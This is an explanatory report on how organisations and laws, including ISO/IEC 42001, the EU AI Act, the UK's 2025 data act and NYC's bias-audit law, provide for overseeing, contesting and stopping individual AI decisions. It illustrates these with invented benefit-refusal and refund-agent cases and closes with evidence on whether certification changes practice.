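# Overseeing, contesting and stopping individual AI decisions: what documentation secures and what it leaves open

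## The individual AI decision and what it means to govern it

An individual AI decision is a single output of an AI system that changes something for a particular person, account or other system. Examples are a refused benefit claim, a declined loan, a rejected job application, and a refund paid or a file deleted by a software agent. AI governance usually deals with AI systems in general, or with one system across everything it does. Organisations write policies, keep risk registers (lists of identified risks with their ratings, owners and planned treatments) and compile technical documentation. Some seek certification against a management standard, which sets out how an organisation should run its processes. A claimant whose benefit does not arrive needs to know whether anyone can examine that particular decision, change it or stop it from taking effect.

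*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) lists what sets an institution's decisions apart from other AI tasks. These decisions leave lasting records and effects, the institution owes an explanation for them, its authority to decide depends on the circumstances of the case, and it remains accountable after the people involved are gone. Decisions about benefits, credit and hiring fit this description well. Many actions by software agents fit it only in part, but they happen faster and in greater numbers.

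### Two invented cases

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a month. It refuses 2,000 of them, and 200 of those refusals are wrong. If every approval is right, the system is right 98% of the time, but one in ten of the people it refuses should have received the money.

The other case is a company's customer-service agent, an AI program that issues refunds on its own by sending instructions to the payment system. It issues 600 refunds an hour, ten hours a day, at an average of $40 each. That is one refund every six seconds, $24,000 an hour and $240,000 a day.

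Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two kinds of wrong decision. One misjudges the truth about a person, and the other misjudges what the person's recorded details warrant. If an office refuses an entitled claimant because the decisive fact is missing from the file, it gets the truth wrong, though it may have read the file correctly. The 200 wrong refusals are errors of the first kind because the claimants were entitled, whatever their files showed.

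### The stages of a decision

| Stage | Benefit claim | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Claim form, income records, eligibility rules | Customer's message, order history, refund policy |
| Output | "Refuse", perhaps with a score | "Refund $40" |
| Commitment | The office enters the refusal and issues the notice | The agent sends the instruction to the payment system |
| Effect | The claimant goes without the money | $40 leaves the company's account |
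| Period for reversal | As long as a back-payment can still repair the harm | As long as the company can cancel the payment or recover it |

An output has no effect on its own. At commitment, a person or a program turns it into an instruction for someone or something else to carry out. At the point of action, that instruction takes effect on a person, an account or a system. For the refund agent, the two may be a second apart. At the benefits office, days can pass between the entry of a refusal and the missed payment, so there is still time for a check that would come far too late for a refund.

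Reversal means undoing the effects of a decision after someone has carried it out. Some effects usually remain reversible longer than others. For example, the office can pay arrears a year later, but it cannot give back a tenancy that the claimant lost in the meantime.

Who makes the commitment depends on how the deployer (the organisation that uses the system under its own authority) has set it up. When AI only advises, a person decides what to do with the advice. Agents, by contrast, decide and then act, and human involvement becomes a design choice, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out. The line between an output and a decision can also be contested in law. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. A firm that supplies only a score may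 therefore already be making a decision in law.

Evidence about one stage of an AI decision proves little about the next. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) therefore sets out an experimental protocol that keeps separate records of the decision, the control instruction that follows from it, the execution and the observed effect. If a supervising program decides to block a refund, its log entry does not show that the payment system received the instruction. Receipt of the instruction does not show that the payment system held the money back, and holding it back does not show that blocking the refund was correct. The protocol also compares the action that someone authorised with the action that the software reports having executed, so a $40 refund that went out as $400 appears as a mismatch. Abak notes that a correctly signed record can still be false. Even without the protocol, a company whose log reads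 "refund stopped" ought to know which of these events the entry refers to.

### Governing an organisation, a system and a decision

ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, is designed for governing an organisation. It specifies processes that a company can follow across dozens of different AI systems.

Conformity assessment governs an AI system. Once the relevant duties under the EU's AI Act apply, a high-risk system will have to undergo this assessment before reaching the market, to check it against requirements on matters such as data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act needs standards that address the risks a product poses to people's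 health, safety and fundamental rights.

That moves attention from the company to the product, but a product still makes thousands of decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain why good evidence about a model settles little about a single case. Validation results and model cards (short documents on a model's performance and design choices) justify using the model on a whole population because of its track record, whereas a challenge concerns one past decision. The burden of proof also shifts from developers and deciding authorities, who have to show that the model is reliable, to the individual, who has to find the error in his or her own case. At the benefits office, the 200 people wrongly refused would learn nothing about their own refusals from a model card that correctly reported 98% accuracy.

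Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), fully in force since 5 February 2026, governs individual decisions. It covers those that are based on personal data, have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and are made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation responsible must have measures that inform the person about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply to each decision the section covers, however well the system performs on average. Refusing someone a benefit would normally qualify, but a $40 refund is unlikely to, so the law leaves most of the agent's 6,000 daily actions to the company's own controls.

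None of this makes the organisational and system instruments defective. Model cards and similar documents describe a system at a point in time and do not run checks or enforce limits, so it is a mistake to expect them to block a payment. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) rightly calls this a difference in purpose.

### Overseeing, contesting and stopping

To oversee a decision, a person assigned by the deployer watches the system and can intervene before its output takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also defines human oversight as monitoring plus intervention, but it applies the term more widely, including to developers who retrain a drifting model and compliance officers who enforce regulations. Such work improves later decisions, but only what the paper calls real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's AI-generated report, affects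 the current one.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, describes the time before an output takes effect as the critical window. Baum and Laux show that how much time has passed does not matter. A batch review each evening counts as oversight of individual refusals if the office sends nothing out until the review is over, but a weekly audit of refusals already sent does not.

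The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes the overseer's power as the ability to override the output, meaning to replace it with a different decision in that case, or to suspend or disregard it. Effective oversight requires more than this formal power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports an argument that overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, are in command of their faculties (an exhausted reviewer is not) and are motivated to do the job properly.

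The person affected by a decision is the one who starts to contest it, usually after it has been acted on, because that is when people find out. That person can't change the decision, so the challenge is only a complaint unless someone else hears it and has the power to change the result. Freiesleben and colleagues add that contestation presumes the decision may be incorrect, whereas what computer scientists call recourse accepts the decision and advises the person on how to get a better one next time. For example, telling a rejected borrower that $5,000 more in income would have secured the loan is recourse, but it doesn't help a borrower whose income the lender recorded wrongly.

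*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to include challenges by operators and third parties as well as by the people affected. The narrower sense is better for designing these mechanisms, because an operator with an override button and a claimant with a refusal letter need different things. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a workable test of what the claimant needs. The person must be able to see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms.

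Stopping means preventing an action from taking effect, or halting the system so that no further actions take effect. A person or a program can do this at any time before the point of action, without knowing what the right decision would have been. The EDPS checklist distinguishes overriding one output from "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator pause or halt the entire system on suspicion of a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, also covers interruption, so in legal usage stopping often falls under oversight. Keeping the terms apart is useful because a stop affects only actions that have not yet taken effect. Halting the refund agent at noon saves the $24,000 it would have paid out by one o'clock but recovers none of the money it paid out that morning.

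### Decisions that pass one test and fail another

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can win challenges to individual decisions without stopping the system that produces them. The scheme, which began in 2015 and involved automation rather than modern AI, raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their income over time. From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made a series of decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging, according to the minister Bill Shorten in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The responsible department did not appeal. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The later inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The report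 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says that the scheme drew heavy public criticism at the end of 2016, but that debts based solely on averaged income were raised until November 2019. Similarly, at the invented benefits office, one successful appeal leaves 199 wrong refusals from that month in place.

The refund agent fails differently. A supervisor with a working off switch can stop the agent at any time, but nobody can review a refund every six seconds, so the individual refunds go unchecked. Contestation will not catch all the mistakes either, because a customer who receives $40 by mistake has no reason to complain.

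A stop can also leave the affected person with nothing to argue against. Suppose a software check blocks a refund because the order falls outside the policy, and the customer sees only the word "declined". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) holds that a system that cannot explain its denials is not contestable, even if its denials are correct.

Of the three, oversight is the easiest to have in name only. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised grades with an algorithm that left about 40% of students with lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A required signature can also be oversight in name only. If a caseworker at the benefits office must approve all 2,000 refusals and clicks through them without judgment,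 then on Baum and Laux's account nobody is overseeing those refusals, even though a human is in the causal chain of each one.

In the UK, the 2025 Act's safeguards apply only where no human had a meaningful part in the decision. If an office's caseworkers properly consider each refusal, the safeguards do not apply, and claimants must rely on whatever other right of appeal they have.

### The dispute over registers and checklists

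Juraj Mavračić, founding director of Symbiotic Dynamics, argues in *Governing AI that actually listens* that organisational instruments such as inventories, risk registers, checklists and after-the-fact reviews "never reach the AI itself". One of the article's examples is a medical device deciding at 2 a.m. whether to give insulin. Conditions will have changed by the time a reviewer has finished a checklist, so the rules have to be built into the device and apply at the moment of decision. *The AI Intervention Layer*, an opinion piece from the IT auditors' association ISACA, extends the criticism to audit trails, arguing that a system is not yet governed if it can only account for its actions afterwards.

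*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reviews 24 sources on AI agents and finds that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 set out what an organisation should govern, but not where to check an approval threshold or how to block an unsafe action. It illustrates the gap with a purchasing agent that may order only from approved suppliers. The agent retrieves an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a company that is not approved. The rule exists, but no check enforces it when the agent sends the order.

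Koch and Wellbrock argue that fairness and contestability are poor candidates for automatic checks in the running system because they depend on judgment and context. Crude checks also cause problems of their own. In another variant of the example, a block on all unlisted suppliers also stops a legitimate emergency purchase.

Defenders of management systems start by asking why such checks are missing. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for use in AI audits, calls governance the primary failure mode in real incidents. It argues that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to test for fairness before deployment, not because bias is technically unsolvable. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that oversight does not happen by itself; an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. The purchasing agent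 case also supports this side, because a stale supplier record is a maintenance failure, which a management system is meant to prevent.

Mavračić is right that a register entry cannot hold back a refund, so a company cannot use its register to prove that it controlled a particular payment. But someone still has to decide that large refunds need a second look, write the limit into the software and notice when it stops working. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* relies on audit experience for its view of whether management systems make people do these things more often. That experience is some evidence of cause and effect, but it comes mostly from organisations that agreed to be audited.

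## What management standards and risk registers require of an individual decision

A management standard can require a benefits office to have a process for reviewing refusals without requiring anyone to review a particular refusal. How far ISO/IEC 42001 applies to individual decisions depends on the wording of its clauses. ISO uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. India has adopted the standard unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full text.

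### Risk assessment and treatment in ISO/IEC 42001

Under the planning duties in Clause 6.1, an organisation has to set criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones, and design a process for assessing risks. For each risk, it works out the possible consequences for itself, individuals and society, along with a realistic likelihood where one applies. A separate impact assessment covers how the system's use and foreseeable misuse could affect people.

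These duties concern AI systems, or groups of them. Clause 8.2 requires the organisation to repeat the risk assessment at intervals it plans itself, or when something significant changes. An office that repeats it once a year will decide 120,000 claims between assessments.

The organisation then chooses how to treat the risks and which controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, from a training course to a block in the payment software. The organisation compares its choices with the 38 reference controls in Annex A and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and left out. Management approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. If managers have accepted that one refusal in ten will be wrong, the plan already allows for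 the 200 people wrongly refused each month.

The standard counts claimants as interested parties, a term that covers anyone a decision affects. But under clause 4.2 the office determines which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements its management system will address. Its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so it cannot ignore the law. Where no law entitles claimants to have their file looked at again, this happens only if the office decides to offer it.

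### Operation and corrective action

Clause 8.1 obliges the organisation to implement the operational controls it has chosen and to monitor whether they work. It must also keep enough records to be confident that its processes ran as planned. This binds the office to its own choices. If its treatment plan requires a caseworker to open every file before a refusal goes out, a refusal that skips this step is a nonconformity, which the standard defines as the non-fulfilment of a requirement.

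Under clause 10.2 the office has to correct a nonconformity and deal with its consequences, as applicable, then find the cause and determine whether similar nonconformities exist. This clause bears more directly on the individual claimant than any other. Correction could mean reopening the claim, and dealing with the consequences could mean paying arrears. Checking for similar nonconformities would mean finding every other claim refused without the review. Such a clause can fail, however, if the organisation does not recognise the nonconformity. In Robodebt, for example, the department did not accept the tribunal's reasoning.

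The clause also does little about a review that took place but reached the wrong result. A caseworker who opened the file and agreed with the software's mistake has followed the rule. The standard's definition of "requirement" includes obligatory expectations, so an auditor could fairly argue that refusing a legally entitled person breaches a requirement whatever the procedure was. But the office is the first to judge whether there was a breach, and the standard gives the claimant no procedure for disputing that judgment.

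### The controls in Annex A, and where override appears

Four groups of controls in Annex A bear most directly on a system in use.

| Control | What an organisation that adopts it must do | What remains open for one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Define what the system's ongoing operation needs, such as performance monitoring and repairs | Whether anyone looks at the claim; the office can track error rates without opening a single file |
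| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Determine when to keep logs, at a minimum while the system is in use | Which facts about the claim the log holds |
| External reporting (A.8.3) | Give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts | Whether anyone replies, or has the power to change the refusal |
| Use of the system (A.9.2 to A.9.4) | Document processes and objectives for responsible use, and keep to the intended use | Whether a person sees the refusal before it goes out |

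Annex B, which gives guidance on each control, suggests that logs can include the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside its intended range. Logs that recorded only outputs outside that range would normally omit a wrongful refusal, because "refuse" is one of the two answers the system is meant to give.

Under this guidance, an employee who is worried about the refusal system can expect more than a claimant whom the system has refused. The guidance adds little on reports from outside, beyond giving unfairness as an example of something people might report. Concerns from employees and contractors should go to qualified people with powers to investigate and resolve them, and those who raise them should be protected from reprisals and get a response within an appropriate time.

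Annex A opens by stating that not all of its controls "are required to be used", and an organisation can design its own instead. A company that leaves any of them out has to justify the omission in its statement of applicability, but it can do so on the grounds that its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary.

A reviewer's authority to override the system has even less support. It appears in the guidance on objectives for responsible use (B.9.3), but not in the main clauses or the controls in Annex A. The guidance recommends that organisations determine where in the life cycle to build in meaningful human oversight, which "can include" human reviewers who check outputs and have authority to override them. An organisation must consider the Annex B guidance when it determines its controls, but under B.1 it need not document or justify leaving parts of it out. The office could therefore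 adopt the control on responsible use but give its reviewers no power to change a refusal, without having to record why.

Annex B mentions intervention in two other places. Information for users can cover how and when to override the system, and a plan for managing failures can describe how to roll the system back or turn off some of its features. Both passages only address documentation. An office that adopts them will have useful instructions for stopping the system, but it still has to build a way to stop it and give someone permission to do so.

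### What a certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is an outside certification body's statement that an organisation's management system, within a stated scope, met the standard when auditors examined it. The organisation sets the scope, which may cover only part of its activities, so anyone relying on a certificate should first check that the scope includes the AI system in question.

Auditors look for evidence that the required processes exist and that the organisation follows them. The standard specifies most of the documents they read: the AI policy, risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability, the treatment plan, proof of staff competence, monitoring results, internal audits, management reviews and records of corrective action. An auditor may also check a sample of refusals to see whether caseworkers reviewed them as set out in the treatment plan. This tests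 the review process, so a refusal that was reviewed as planned but was still wrong can pass. The auditor never sees most of the month's other refusals.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, makes a similar distinction: ISO certification shows whether an organisation followed the right procedures, but not whether a particular system may run in a particular setting. Saparning is promoting an alternative scheme and has reason to stress this gap, but the text of ISO/IEC 42001 supports the description. Finding out whether certified organisations treat people better in practice would require empirical evidence beyond the text.

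### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance that divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Saparning describes it as intentionally non-prescriptive, with no thresholds or decision rules. A hospital could follow all of it and still not know whether its AI system is safe enough to use.

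The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is more explicit about override than the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. Version 1.0, published in January 2023, includes appeal and override among the mechanisms it recommends for monitoring a deployed system. It also recommends having ways to deactivate a system whose results depart from its intended use. It leaves each organisation to decide who hears an appeal, how quickly and with what power.

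Saparning's own remedy also assesses deployments rather than individual decisions. It would score a deployment on five dimensions, including control and auditability, and authorise it only if every score cleared a threshold set for that sector and jurisdiction. Authorisation could carry conditions, such as a mandatory human veto. Without such a condition, the benefits system could be validly authorised and keep issuing 200 wrong refusals a month.

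### Articles 9, 11 and 17 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this voluntary practice mandatory for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The provider, meaning the party that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, test the system and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system reaches the market and keep it up to date. Article 17 requires a quality management system. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* lists its elements, including design control, testing, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and a framework that assigns responsibilities to management and staff.

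All three articles bind the provider. A benefits office that buys its system is a deployer, so these duties fall on its supplier. An office that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer, since the Act also covers systems an organisation puts into service itself.

The Act's Annex III lists deciding who is eligible for public benefits as a high-risk use, but not refunding customers. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system whose intended purpose matches no listed use is not high-risk, so Articles 9, 11 and 17 do not apply to the refund agent. The same guidelines say that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so an office cannot take its benefits system out of these rules by adding a reviewer. Under the UK's 2025 Act, by contrast, meaningful human involvement does remove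 a decision from the statutory safeguards.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed whether or not the supporting standards are ready.

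Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 required systems intended for use by public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, written in late July 2026, called it unclear whether the Omnibus delays the dates for public authorities. A benefits office with an existing system should get legal advice before relying on the general rule.

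### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for the Act

The European Commission prefers to build on international standards where it can. It decided against building on ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

ISO/IEC 42001 and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard written to support the Act, define risk differently. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which may be positive or negative, and the organisation looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. The draft European standard defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people, and excludes the management of risks that organisations themselves face. If an office's stated objective is to reduce spending, a wrongful refusal could count as a positive effect under the ISO definition,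 although the office would still have to assess the consequences for the claimant.

Smith explains that a standard supporting the Act must not let providers make arbitrary decisions, such as selecting from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows. A provider can't exclude a legal requirement by writing a justification.

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, therefore wrote EN 18286, a quality management standard specifically for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft sent out for comment, uses "quality" to mean compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. An annex maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company with an existing management system does not have to start again.

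CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval of EN 18286 to June 2026, and its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirms the standard's publication. The Commission then cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the Digital Policy Alert tracker records it as applicable from 14 October 2026. Citation gives it a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks in the EU. Providers that implement EN 18286 are presumed to conform with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, so an authority that disagrees has to prove that they do not.

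The presumption does not cover Article 9 or the Act's rules on human oversight. Human oversight has a separate draft standard. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that EN 18286 was still the only standard cited and that the rest were in development.

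EN 18286 changes less for an individual refusal than its legal status might suggest. The 2025 draft has clauses on monitoring, serious incidents and nonconformities, but its table of contents lists none on reviewing or appealing a particular output. The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. No figure in it rules out a rate of one wrong refusal in ten, though a supplier would have to justify that rate by reference to the state of the art.

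Outside scrutiny is also limited. Smith notes that providers of most high-risk systems check their own quality management systems. The supplier of a benefits system, for example, would normally assess itself. For biometric identification, independent assessors called notified bodies examine the documentation, the procedures for keeping the system adequate, and later changes.

### One row of a risk register

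A risk register condenses all this planning into a table. The benefits office might have this row:

| Risk | Likelihood | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | Medium | Human review |

A "medium" risk rating could refer to several probabilities. The chance that a claim ends in a wrongful refusal is 2%, the chance that a given refusal is wrong is 10%, and the chance that the office wrongly refuses at least one person this month is close to 100%. The office needs to record which one it means before anyone can tell whether the risk has grown.

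The treatment is vaguer still. Two offices could both satisfy the row and give claimants very different protection.

| Question the row leaves open | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A caseworker who can award the benefit | An analyst who can only report errors to the software supplier |
| Before or after the refusal takes effect? | Before the notice goes out | At the end of the month, after the missed payment |
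| With how much time? | 15 minutes a file, for all 2,000 refusals | 15 minutes a file, for a sample of 50 |
| What happens if nobody reviews? | The notice stays on hold and a manager gets an alert | The notice goes out anyway |

The second office's sample of 50 would contain about five wrong refusals. Even if the analyst spotted all five and persuaded someone to reverse them, the other 195 would stand.

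The first office needs 500 hours of review a month, which takes four caseworkers if each has 125 hours a month for this work. If it has only two, they review 1,000 refusals and leave another 1,000 unchecked, of which about 100 are wrong. What happens to those 100 people depends on the last line of the table. If the office sends the notices anyway, they are refused money they are entitled to. If it holds the notices, they wait without money, and the backlog grows by 1,000 files every month. Paying everyone in the queue would spare them but also send money to about 900 people who are not entitled to it. The register row is consistent with all of these outcomes.

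A risk register is only a summary, and a well-run office will have the details in its treatment plan or staff procedures. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify what those details must be, so a reader who sees only the register row, or only the certificate, cannot tell whether the office has them.

### The case for registers and management systems

An office cannot add a review step to a system it doesn't know it has. Large organisations acquire AI piecemeal, often as a feature of software they already use, and they have to find out what is running to set the scope of a management system. Annex A also includes controls for documenting each system's data, tools and computing resources, and the people who work on it. To block a faulty output later, a team will need to know where the output comes from and who can change the software.

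Deciding who owns each risk is just as basic. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets an EU code for providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build. The code separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also requires providers to allocate staff, money, information and computing power to the people who hold these responsibilities. The code addresses much larger risks than a wrongful refusal, but the division suits the benefits office well. The head of claims might own the risk of wrongful refusal, a data team might track the error rate, the board might oversee both, and internal audit might check that the others do their jobs. It is then clear who has to act if the reviewers fall behind.

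ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to ensure that resources for the management system are available. A head of claims who asks for two more caseworkers can cite that clause and the risk register entry in support. Without them, the request would be treated like any other bid for staff. The corrective action requirement in clause 10.2 also helps. An office that takes it seriously will look for the cause of a skipped review and for other claimants it affected, whereas a busy team might fix only the one file.

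Management systems can also give force to controls that act on the decision itself. Nothing in the standard prevents the office from rewriting its row like this:

| Risk | Likelihood | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | 10% of refusals, measured monthly | The software sends no refusal notice until a caseworker with power to award the benefit has opened the file and recorded a decision. After five working days without one, the file goes to the team manager and the notice stays blocked. |

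Once the office has adopted this treatment, clause 8.1 requires it to implement the control and monitor whether it works. An auditor can take 20 refusals and compare the time of each caseworker's decision with the time the notice went out. Any notice sent before the decision is a nonconformity that the office has to deal with. The refund company could make its control checkable in the same way by replacing "staff monitor refunds" with a rule that the payment system rejects any refund above $200 without a supervisor's approval.

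The rewritten row lets an outsider check whether the promised review came before the refusal. It does not ensure that the caseworker reads the file carefully, and somebody has to program and test the block. ISO/IEC 42001 allows the office to keep the vague row instead, and an auditor could certify the office with that row in place if management had accepted the residual risk and the office met the standard's other requirements.

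## Evidence on whether certification and documentation rules change practice

Even a precise register entry or a certificate does not show that a benefits office wrongly refuses fewer people than offices without one. Showing that requires data on the refusals.

### What a convincing study would compare

Suppose the office gains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its wrong refusals fall from 200 a month to 150. Over the same period, wrong refusals at similar offices without a certificate fall from 200 to 160, perhaps because all the offices received the same software update. Certification can explain only about 10 of the 50 fewer wrong refusals a month.

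Even the 10 may have another cause. Certification takes money and staff time, so the organisations that seek it are probably already better run and might have improved anyway. Researchers try to correct for this by pairing each certified organisation with an uncertified one that looked equally likely to seek a certificate, but they can match only on recorded characteristics. The data will not show, for example, that an organisation had a new head of claims who wanted both to cut errors and to get a certificate.

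The study should also have independent caseworkers decide a random sample of refusals again, to measure how many were wrong. Counting completed impact assessments only measures paperwork, and counting successful appeals can mislead, because an office that makes appealing harder will have fewer of them. The reviews would be expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong refusals from 10% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 3,200 refusals from certified offices and as many from the others. At 15 minutes a file, reviewing them would take 1,600 hours.

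If such a study found little or no effect, the remedy would depend on the reason. Staff may not be following the rules, often because nobody enforces them, and more inspectors would help. But staff may also follow every rule without changing any decisions, because the rules don't address the decisions themselves. One way to tell the difference is to ask what full compliance would have changed for a single refused claimant.

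### What ISO 9001 suggests about ISO/IEC 42001

ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, dates from 1987, so researchers have had time to study what happened to companies that adopted it. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. They estimated each company's likelihood of adopting the standard from its recorded characteristics, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters. They report that about six companies in a thousand adopted the standard each year in the data used for the matching.

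The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment and payroll also grew faster, according to the working-paper version of *Quality Management and Job Quality*. If the weakest non-adopters had already closed, the adopters were outgrowing the stronger ones that remained, which makes the growth result more impressive.

This is good evidence that certified companies did better than similar uncertified ones, but weaker evidence that the standard caused the difference. For example, a large customer may insist on ISO 9001 before signing a contract, and the contract could account for the growth. Matching can't rule this out unless the data include the contract.

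A certificate is also a crude measure of a company's daily practice. Some certified companies may follow their written procedures, while others get the paperwork in order shortly before an audit, which organisational researchers call decoupling. A comparison of certified and uncertified companies averages over both kinds of certificate holder, so it can show a real average benefit even if many of them have changed very little.

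ISO/IEC 42001 shares ISO 9001's basic design of planning, operation, internal audit and corrective action, so it can probably change how a willing organisation runs too. It is much less clear that the people subject to the organisation's decisions would gain, since survival and sales are benefits to the company. A company that sells faulty parts loses customers, but a refused claimant can't go to another benefits office, and in the short run each wrongful refusal saves the office money.

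AI errors are also harder to measure than faulty parts. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* notes that ISO/IEC 42001 gives limited guidance on turning a risk into something an evaluator can measure. It discusses published tests of whether an early version of GPT-4 leaked personal data. The model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. Companies using different prompts could therefore all truthfully record that they had tested the model for leaks, yet report very different results.

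ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, so long-term studies of certified organisations are not yet possible. A vendor who cites the ISO 9001 research to support an AI certificate is relying on an analogy between the two standards.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 is more directly relevant because it concerns AI in hiring. Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use certain automated hiring and promotion tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool is in use.

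The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching that law.

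Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations, some of them vendors of the tools. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

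The rest are not necessarily breaking the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the interview 60% can therefore fall outside the law. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell a violation from an exemption, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

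There are some signs that not all employers follow the rules. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 with a report for 2024. In the other 12 cases, the employer may have stopped using the tool or put the new report somewhere hard to find.

The evidence of weak enforcement is firmer. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the agency, which relies on complaints to find violations. The agency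 has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

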